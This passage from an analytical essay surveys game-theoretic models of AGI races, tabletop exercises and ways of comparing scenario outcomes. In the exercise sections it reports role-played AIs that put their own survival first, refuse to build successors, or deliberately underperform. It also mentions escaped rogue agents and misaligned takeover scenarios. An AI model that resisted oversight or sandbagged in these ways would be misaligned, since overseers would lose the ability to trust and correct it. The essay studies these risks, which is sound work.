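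Their worked example is a border incident between two states, with a third acting as mediator. In one tree, the aggressor retaliates and the defender escalates. In the other, the aggressor holds back, the defender withdraws, and the aggressor and the mediator form a diplomatic channel. Pitz and Ferraz measure the distance between the trees by comparing their outcomes, their coalitions and the aggressor's main action. The distance is 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it falls only to 0.78 when they give most of the weight to the outcomes. Analysts can use such distances to check whether a conclusion still holds when they build a tree slightly differently. But any errors in the experts' judgments carry over into the distances, and a precise figure may make a guess about an actor's fears look more scientific than it is.

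When probabilities are uncertain, the analysts also have to choose a decision rule. Pitz and Ferraz list three standard ones. An actor can maximise expected value using its best guess for each probability. It can ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Or it can use maxmin expected utility, which means calculating each option's expected value under the least favourable probabilities in a range, then picking the option with the highest value.

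Using maxmin expected utility can change the company's decision. Suppose its leaders set v at 0.2. With the original probabilities, racing is worth 0.6 and slowing down 0.555, so they race. Now suppose they accept that the risk from racing could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the chance of being overtaken anywhere from 10% to 50%. At worst, racing is worth 0.4 and slowing down 0.425, so under this rule they slow down, even though the midpoint of each range is the original probability. The rule doesn't always favour caution. If they were much less sure about the rival than about their own AI, it could lead them to race.

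### How much safety can a lead buy?

In a decision tree with a fixed 30% chance of being overtaken, the rival's progress is a chance event that the leader's choices don't affect. In a game, the rival also chooses, and its choice depends on what it expects the leader to do. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

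The best-known game about AI races is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. The payoff 1 − e plays the same role as v in the decision tree.

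Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − D, which is then roughly its chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower is content to lose if (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which means s is at most D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is above 1.

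With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the risk falls to 50%, even with the same technology and lead. The decision tree depended on how the leader felt about the rival, but in the game the rival's feelings about the leader matter just as much, because a rival that dreads losing will take more risks to overtake. A leader could therefore make itself safer by promising to share the benefits of winning, if the rival believed the promise.

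Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams or giving them better information can increase the danger. A team that knows exactly how far ahead its rival is can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win. In their model, however, each team chooses only once, so no team can use the information to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

### Should a country accelerate?

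Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out the incentives behind players' investment decisions. In their model for RAND, two countries each choose either to develop AGI at their normal speed or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks.

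The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, each loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe, no matter who wins.

A country whose rival is holding back can raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. The higher chance adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its average payoff, but accelerating also lowers its payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate and both end up worse off than if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. If c is larger, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

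If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2 (values invented for illustration), the expected gain from accelerating alone is 18. The table shows one country's payoff when the loss from a catastrophe is low and when it is high.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 78 | 58 |
| It holds back alone | 42 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 40 |

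Even with the larger loss, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, since it gets 40 by accelerating and only 22 by holding back. Fear of a catastrophe is therefore not enough to stop the race. Each government also has to believe that the other is holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification so heavily. Plan A's inspectors would provide that verification.

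This would change if a second racer added enough risk, because a country might then do better to hold back even while the other raced. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost as one of the assumptions that future work could change.

They also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be a country's interim earnings when both hold back and F its earnings when it accelerates alone. If each country commits to one speed until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

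C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With the lower cost in the table, the last bracket is 8. Careful development then has to earn about 0.4 more than accelerating alone if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, and 8 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is easier to sustain if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats. Under that threat, when AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon, restraint only requires that both countries earn more when both hold back than when both accelerate.

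Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed, but in a real race p would probably fall as AGI came closer. The threat of future punishment would then weaken, because there might be no future rounds. An agreement that worked for years could therefore collapse in the last few months, when the AI is most dangerous.

### How long does a lead last?

The temptation to accelerate depends on the size of A − B, which in turn depends on whether the winner stays ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND study, Sytsma (2026) models two economies, one of which starts with better AI. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware, and some versions also include a gap in capital.

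These gaps can widen because better AI may speed up AI research, and because wider use produces experience that improves the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. They can also narrow, for example because the follower imitates the leader or because it is difficult to invest quickly. A 10% lead that grows by 5% a month doubles in about 14 months, while one that shrinks by 5% a month halves in roughly the same time. These rates are invented, but they show how two similar leads can have opposite results.

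Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but wide use and reinvested profits could also produce it without one. A follower had a much better chance of preventing dominance if it acted while the gap was small, and it had little chance of stopping an intelligence explosion that was already under way.

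The company in the example could therefore lose little or a great deal by giving up three months. If imitation is strong, it loses little, because its lead would have shrunk anyway. But Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that countries can deploy it reliably, and leaves out misalignment. The simulations therefore help to estimate what the company would lose by slowing down, but not how much safety it would gain.

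### Sabotage instead of speed

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate. But each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since repetition helps to sustain cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But repetition helps only if the players have enough to gain from future cooperation, and a country that expects a wonder weapon next year may expect little such gain. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version,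 which includes growing risks to both countries from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI.

Sabotage may also be harder than it is in these games. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, but a RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry out the necessary sabotage without nuclear weapons. If so, the two countries might still hack each other constantly, but neither could count on sabotage to stop the other.

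### Does it matter how many companies race?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

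Each company expects to benefit when somebody reaches AGI, as long as the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative, but the companies race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

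Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five equally good companies compete for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 150. Each company's expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 150 = −31, so all five would be better off if AGI were impossible. But a company that dropped out would lose its chance at the prize. Even if its departure cut the risk to 25%, its expected payoff would fall to −0.25 × 150 = −37.5. A chief executive in this position could sincerely warn the public about AI and keep building it.

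*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for a similar situation between two states. Each state has to weigh the advantage of being first against time for safety research. If a disaster would hurt both states equally whoever caused it, fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of companies is below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Above that number, more resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers or a cautious public AI project can sometimes help. A government can't tell from these results whether an industry with three or four leading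 companies is above or below the critical number.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about competition. In its model, disaster strikes if the players' dangerous activity passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but additional ones make the players less reckless. The two models describe danger differently, and nobody knows which fits AI better. The claim that more companies make a race more dangerous is therefore weaker than it looks from the later paper alone.

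### What would a common speed limit achieve?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Three companies go through a takeoff that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a system that capable, k is the danger added by each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn, but also means living longer with each dangerous system.

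When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common limit on research that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Companies race partly because each counts only some of the danger its speed adds, and partly because each wants the prize for finishing first. Gan removes these two causes in both possible orders and, averaging the results, attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the prize.

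The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the prize accounts for about 44% of the difference. The model can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, as it is in *AI 2027*. In that case, keeping the strength of the competition fixed makes the companies race even faster.

Gan's formulas also suggest that a speed limit would have to be strict to lengthen the takeoff much. Halving the share of a company's computing power used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, would delay the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months. With the 5% share that the AI Futures Project has proposed, the takeoff would last about 33 months. Stretching it to 69 months would require a share of roughly 0.06%, which is close to a ban for the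 first few years.

If only one company adopts the common limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit disappears. Gan expects even less from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, publishing every discovery immediately works much better, because no company can get ahead. This result supports the research transparency in Plan A, although real companies would publish late and withhold some discoveries.

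### Could companies slow down by themselves?

Companies might slow down without government intervention if each expected the others to respond to its actions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a constant rate, which is a fraction g of a racing company's speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits.

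Suppose the two companies are equally advanced and safety has kept up with both. They do better by advancing only as fast as safety does than by racing forever if the danger from racing is greater than (1 − g) times the rate at which their profits grow when both race. Here g is the speed at which safety improves as a fraction of the speed at which racing companies advance. For example, if safety improves half as fast as racing companies advance and their profits would grow by 20% a year, the danger has to exceed about 10% a year.

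Two companies may race even if both want to slow down together. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint from a tied start is not. When the danger is high, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, both are possible, and the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Public statements such as Amodei's call to pace the frontier could matter in this middle range, because they might change expectations without changing anyone's profits. They would do little if companies thought the danger was low.

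Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their newest systems, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information increases danger, but the teams in its model can't respond to what they learn. Real AI companies can respond, which is a reason to favour openness about internal systems.

In the unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to cut safety to almost nothing because they have better alternatives. They could, for instance, draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research. Using the risks from the first example, two equal companies that race each have a 30% chance of winning safely. If they toss a coin instead and the winner develops AI slowly, each has a 37.5% chance before the toss. Both should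 accept the coin toss, but afterwards the loser has a strong incentive to resume development in secret.

### Should the company that is behind pause?

Most proposals ask the leader to slow down. Another idea, which its supporters call "pausing from behind", is for the laggard to stop first. A laggard that can't win can still make the winner's AI safer by removing the leader's reason to hurry.

In the first example, suppose the rival has no chance of catching up, but the leader doesn't know that, so it races and succeeds 60% of the time. If the rival stops and proves that it has stopped, slowing down is worth 0.75 to the leader and racing only 0.6, so the leader slows down. The rival gains too if it prefers the leader's success to an AI takeover.

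The decision is harder if the rival has a 10% chance of overtaking. Let w be the value the rival puts on the leader's success. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.6w + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.54w + 0.05, while pausing is worth 0.75w, so the rival should pause if w is more than about 0.24. A rival that expects a share of the benefits might well pause, but one that expects the leader to dominate it forever would not.

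Once the leader slows down, a laggard that paused because it had no chance may have one again, and the leader knows this. So the laggard has to make its pause hard to reverse, perhaps by handing over some of its chips, and the leader has to be able to check that it has. If there are several laggards, all of them may have to pause.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a further reason for doubt. When companies in the model show restraint, the one behind races until it catches up, and the leader pauses once its AI is far enough ahead of safety. The laggard earns more as its AI improves, and its progress adds no danger while it is behind, because only the most advanced system creates risk. Pausing from behind makes more sense if second place is worth nothing and the leader is racing mainly out of fear. A Chinese company with millions of customers has plenty to gain from second place, so it is a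 poor candidate to pause first.

### A company is not one person

Nearly all these models treat a company or country as one person with fixed preferences, but a committee may make the decision, as in *AI 2027*. Suppose the three members of a committee agree on every probability in the first example but set v at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95. A single person with the average v of 0.55 would slow down, but the committee would vote two to one to race. Adding a member or giving the chair a veto could change the decision even if none of the original members changed their mind.

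The decision-makers' interests may also differ from the organisation's. A chief executive whose company falls behind could lose their job long before anyone finds out whether the AI was safe. Staff might resign and take what they know to a competitor. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, while Gan and the Chicago economists model companies without a government. In practice, a company can lobby its government while the government threatens to nationalise it.

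Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, but the countries may disagree about the danger. If one thinks c is small, it accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried country then does better by accelerating too. One country's low estimate of c is therefore enough to start a race, even if that estimate is wrong.

These models also leave out the AI as a player. They treat misalignment as a probability or a loss, but a system like Agent-4 could distort the probabilities that the company puts into its tree. The models also don't usually distinguish between good and bad ways of keeping control. A success worth 1 to the leader could mean shared prosperity or rule by a few executives, and the leader's score may be higher under rule by a few executives.

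Scenario bundle analysis handles divided organisations better than the race models do, because analysts can list the chief executive, the board and the safety team as separate actors. Pitz and Ferraz treat a coalition as unstable and let it break up if its members' attitudes differ too much. But a tree with five actors who each make four yes-or-no decisions has more than a million paths, and experts would struggle to rank even a hundred endings. Tabletop exercises avoid this problem by following only the path that the players choose.

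## What do role-playing exercises show about how the actors choose?

In tabletop exercises about AGI, the players usually race, leave safety until late and struggle to keep agreements. This supports the more pessimistic scenarios, but less than it seems to, because the rules of the games push players toward this behavior.

### How a game produces a branch

Suppose a dozen people play out the story of the company with the odd test result. Some run the company, some run its rival, and others play the American and Chinese governments. A facilitator describes the starting situation and tells each team what it would know, so the company's team might hear about the test while the American team doesn't. The teams then talk, bargain and decide what to do. Perhaps the company keeps the result quiet and China tries to steal the system.

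The facilitator works out the consequences. If an action might fail, the facilitator sets the odds and somebody rolls a die. A theft might succeed on a five or a six, for example, and the company would then start the next turn with most of its lead gone. The game continues until the story reaches an ending or time runs out. Another group can then start from the same situation and produce a different branch.

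Role-playing games are better for finding out what people in a given position tend to choose than for measuring the effect of a single choice. Two runs of a game also differ in their players, dice rolls and facilitator's rulings, whereas the writer of a scenario can change one decision and keep everything else the same. *AI 2027*, a written scenario, does not show what people would tend to choose, since two members of its committee switch sides without explanation.

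### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The most detailed published account of such games is *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). It reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours. A group of researchers, mostly based in Britain, began developing the game in 2018.

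The four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team divides its research effort among technologies and takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Because they get only two, they have to decide what deserves their attention. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then decides the results of all the teams' moves at once and updates each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

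Teams do research to move up a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This category is broader than AGI, which in the game means one kind of top-level system, an agent that pursues goals. Along the way, new AI products cause problems that lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

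Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that community work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, including staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers, as well as students. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Nearly half the games were in Britain, and none were in China.

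The three facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. For the study, each of them listed recurring patterns, using whatever forms they had as reminders. They then grouped their answers into 12 clusters of behaviour in a session led by a colleague who had never run the game. The findings are therefore the facilitators' recollections, and their frequency is reported with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts.

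### Racing first and safety last

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important and then put most of their effort into making AI more capable, often in secret. Near the end of a game, they rushed to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect some of these teams did so to gain soft power.

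No team delayed deploying a top-level system because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. If 30 games reached that point and each was an independent test, zero delays would suggest that fewer than about one team in ten would wait. The result is also surprising because many players already worried about AI and might have been expected to be more careful than a typical executive.

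However, the players have good reasons not to wait in a game. Teams have victory conditions and know that the session is about to end. A team that delays on the last turn never gets to finish, whereas a real company that waits three months still has a business. The players also risk nothing worse than losing a game. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a partial counterexample to the players' behavior, although that model was presumably far less powerful than the AI in the last turn.

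Some players agreed to pause before anyone had reached the top level, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. Still, these games suggest that a pause is easier to agree on while nobody has a finished system to give up.

Several teams often reached the top level together on the last turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. If each of three teams had a 70% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 34% of the time. The rules therefore make it dangerous for several teams to finish together, so the games can't show whether more competitors make a real race riskier.

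### Governments, blocs and broken agreements

The government teams were slow to act. Some government players were still busy with misinformation and data rules when companies were automating large parts of the economy. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously. The games can show that players rarely used their chance to act early, but not how slow a real government would be.

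Companies usually sided with their own government. The players running China and its technology company often sat at the same table and planned their turns together, although nobody had told them to. American companies wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were more likely to act without their government's knowledge. Late in the game, the American government sometimes formed a partnership with them, but the companies often kept the final decision on deployment.

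The parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one of them usually cheated. The facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Being asked privately probably gives some players the idea of cheating. Even so, the broken agreements are a reason for caution about a plan like *AI 2040*'s Plan A.

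In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Cyber theft was also common, and some teams learned only at the end that a rival had copied their work. The facilitators became more worried about war between the great powers. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because their players tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States.

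The exercises' portrayal of China is weak evidence about the country, because most of the players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable in Chinese roles. They even had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The facilitators report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements, but this may reflect the players' politics more than how any future president would act.

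Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and analysed it, and they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also regularly compared notes, so their matching recollections are not independent evidence. The game centres on large companies and leaves little room for start-ups such as OpenAI, which proved very important.

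### When somebody plays the AI

None of the four teams in Intelligence Rising plays an AI system, but the exercise behind *AI 2027* includes that role. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 runs of the exercise. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group has run more than 30 versions, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people.

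The exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it is the last point at which its predictions feel at all robust. After that, it expects governments to consider extreme moves. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertises a version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. Its roles include the American government, China, the press and public, the AI systems, and both the leaders and the safety team of the leading company. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months.

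In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued, and learned that it wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. As the months passed, his character became more capable than any human, and Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did. A facilitator can compensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed, but then the result depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks such an AI would be.

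Most runs end with superintelligence, according to the AI Futures Project. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. Sometimes the governments do so little that power passes to the leading company. There seems to be no published count of how often the leader slows down, which would be the most useful number for the company in the example. A count of how often the AI turned out to be misaligned would be much less useful, because that can depend on a dice roll.

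Players have also described two games that changed one of the main actors. In one, a competent American president who feared an AI takeover arranged an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the competent and worried leaders were Chinese, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an America that didn't want a deal. These games give a reason for *AI 2040* to put its main decision in Washington, but two games can't establish that American leadership is necessary, especially as Kokotajlo thought the Chinese players could have been bolder.

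### Moves that a single author might miss

The best defence of these exercises is that players do things the organisers wouldn't have thought of. The lie detectors mentioned earlier are one example. In another run, all the AI systems were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* faces the same problem but designs Agent-5 anyway.

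In a third run, the American AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and took this as proof of misalignment. After the game, the AI's player explained that they had wanted to give the world a smoother transition. The company with the odd test result could also mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one.

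Stories like these are useful because even one game can show that a move is possible and that intelligent people can misread it. Showing that the move is likely takes many more games, and the retold ones are a poor guide to how likely a move is because people naturally pick the strange games to retell.

### Exercises for officials

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises to explore what a government would do in a crisis. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours as the senior members of the president's National Security Council, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. They respond to a prepared crisis, receive an update, and respond again. Nobody plays the other side, so the exercises are better evidence of how officials might reason than of how events would unfold.

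The Two Moonshots scenario is the closest match to the example company's situation. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times for another *Infinite Potential* report. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. The players wanted a way to check both claims. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. If a company asks the government for help slowing down, the government might therefore help it speed up instead.

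The players split as the decision tree would predict. Those who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give whoever got it first a lasting advantage also wanted to act more aggressively, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures.

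In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. The players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real government might have to act without ever finding out, and could retaliate against China for an attack by an escaped AI.

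In other exercises, someone does play the rival. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes one from April 2025 about Chinese AGI, in which participants played China as well as American agencies such as the CIA. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held that spring with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. So at least some officials have practised for these decisions, although they might choose differently in a real crisis.

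### Does role-play predict real decisions?

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested how well role-playing predicts decisions in real conflicts. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), he disguised six conflicts whose outcomes were already known and asked people to pick the actual decision from a short list. Students using their own judgment were right 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When groups of students instead played the parties and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

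In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School then asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, experts' predictions were right 31% of the time and novices' 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who played the roles and interacted were right 60% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who writes a scenario alone, because most of that work is imagining what each side would do.

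How much these results show is disputed. The study may have been unfair to game theory, because the game theorists made quick predictions from written descriptions rather than from carefully built models. Hundreds of people took part in the role-playing, but they covered only a handful of conflicts, some of which the later studies reused. Green and Armstrong, who promoted the method, also did much of the testing.

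The conflicts were also simpler than an AI race. They included a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists, and each test covered one decision with a few options. An AGI exercise involves many decisions in sequence. If players had a 60% chance of getting each one right, they would get four in a row right only about 13% of the time. Green's players also played human roles, and nobody has tested whether a person can predict what a superintelligence would do.

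The students in his studies did well without being diplomats or union leaders, which answers the common complaint that players aren't really presidents or chief executives. But unlike many players of AI games, the students hadn't signed up because of strong views about the conflict.

Green's method also has several groups play the same conflict and uses the share of groups that reach each decision as the forecast. There are now enough AGI exercises to try something similar. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. But the published reports on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency summarise discussions instead of counting decisions, and the players in them never faced an opponent who could respond.

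## How are the outcomes of different branches described and compared?

To count how scenarios or exercises end, an analyst must first decide which endings belong in the same category. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people become rich and diseases disappear, but 10 to 20 people control the AI. One analyst could classify this as a good future and another as a dictatorship.

Analysts can describe an ending as a story, a category, a position on a chart, a probability or a payoff. The shorter descriptions are easier to compare but leave out things people care about.

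### From a story to a point on a chart

When it announced *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project said it wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions "like doom or utopia". A story shows readers how its ending came about and what it would be like to live in. But it doesn't show how likely that ending is, and vivid details may make the ending seem more likely than it should.

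The review *Plan A by AI 2040* describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The reviewer expects that, like most science fiction, it makes the future easier to understand and relate to than the real one will be. In the story, Plan A leaves power divided among several centres, but the reviewer is only about 70% confident that it would do so in reality.

Outcomes are easier to count as categories than as stories. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo ranked five problems that superintelligence would cause, from least to most worrying: misuse by weak actors such as terrorists, job loss, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. One ending can easily include several of these, since a war could help a dictator or a misaligned AI take over.

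Some outcomes are also hard to classify. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, two misaligned AI systems end up with three quarters of the resources in space, while humans keep the rest under their own world government. One analyst could say that humans avoided a takeover because they still control their own affairs, while another could count the same outcome as a takeover because humans lost most of their future to misaligned AI. The two would then report different takeover rates from the same set of stories. Even a clear takeover could mean either extinction or a comfortable life without power, because a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving people the Earth.

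Charts avoid some of these arguments about borders. Globaia's *How It Could Go* arranges 26 possible futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. It notes that most of them involve surrendering control, but that depends on which futures were included. Adding 20 more kinds of democracy to the list could have produced the opposite result.

The control axis also treats humanity as one group, although almost nobody has a say in what the AI does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan A finishes near the other end of the axis, close to a comfortable AI takeover, because by 2040 people have handed so much over to AI systems that they couldn't shut everything down if they wanted to. Unlike in a takeover, people chose this handover after years of testing the AI, but the chart has no axis for that.

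### Who gets what in a good future?

The category "good future" doesn't specify who governs or owns that future. Even Plan A, which the AI Futures Project designed to spread power widely, pays people very different amounts depending on where they live. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the payments in the version online on 4 October 2026. American adults receive $45,000 each in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, down from $1.6 million in an earlier version. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years.

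An American therefore gets about 38 times as much as a foreigner in 2032 and about 110 times as much three years later. The scenario describes this as "a concession to political reality", not as fair. An extra $9,000 a year would still transform many people's lives, especially if goods became much cheaper, but foreigners might view the arrangement less favorably than Americans would.

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, everyone also gets a share of the reachable universe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post objects that this would give huge regions to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replies that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that few settlers would keep the same dogma for thousands of years. A third thinks settlers might keep it, because once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, some will do so, and others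 will copy them to prove their own loyalty.

The scenario forbids slavery and torture in these regions, but its supplement on space says it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what such rules cover. So these readers disagree about whether the same ending is good, though a table of outcomes would count it as one great future.

### How do the plans in AI 2040 compare?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both scenarios, assigns probabilities to the plans in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. He assumes that each attempt begins in early 2029 and gives his median across the better and worse ways of carrying out the plan. Takeoff here means the period between AI that automates coding and AI that is capable of taking over the world. The last column shows the range among five of the scenario's six authors.

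| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks alone | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
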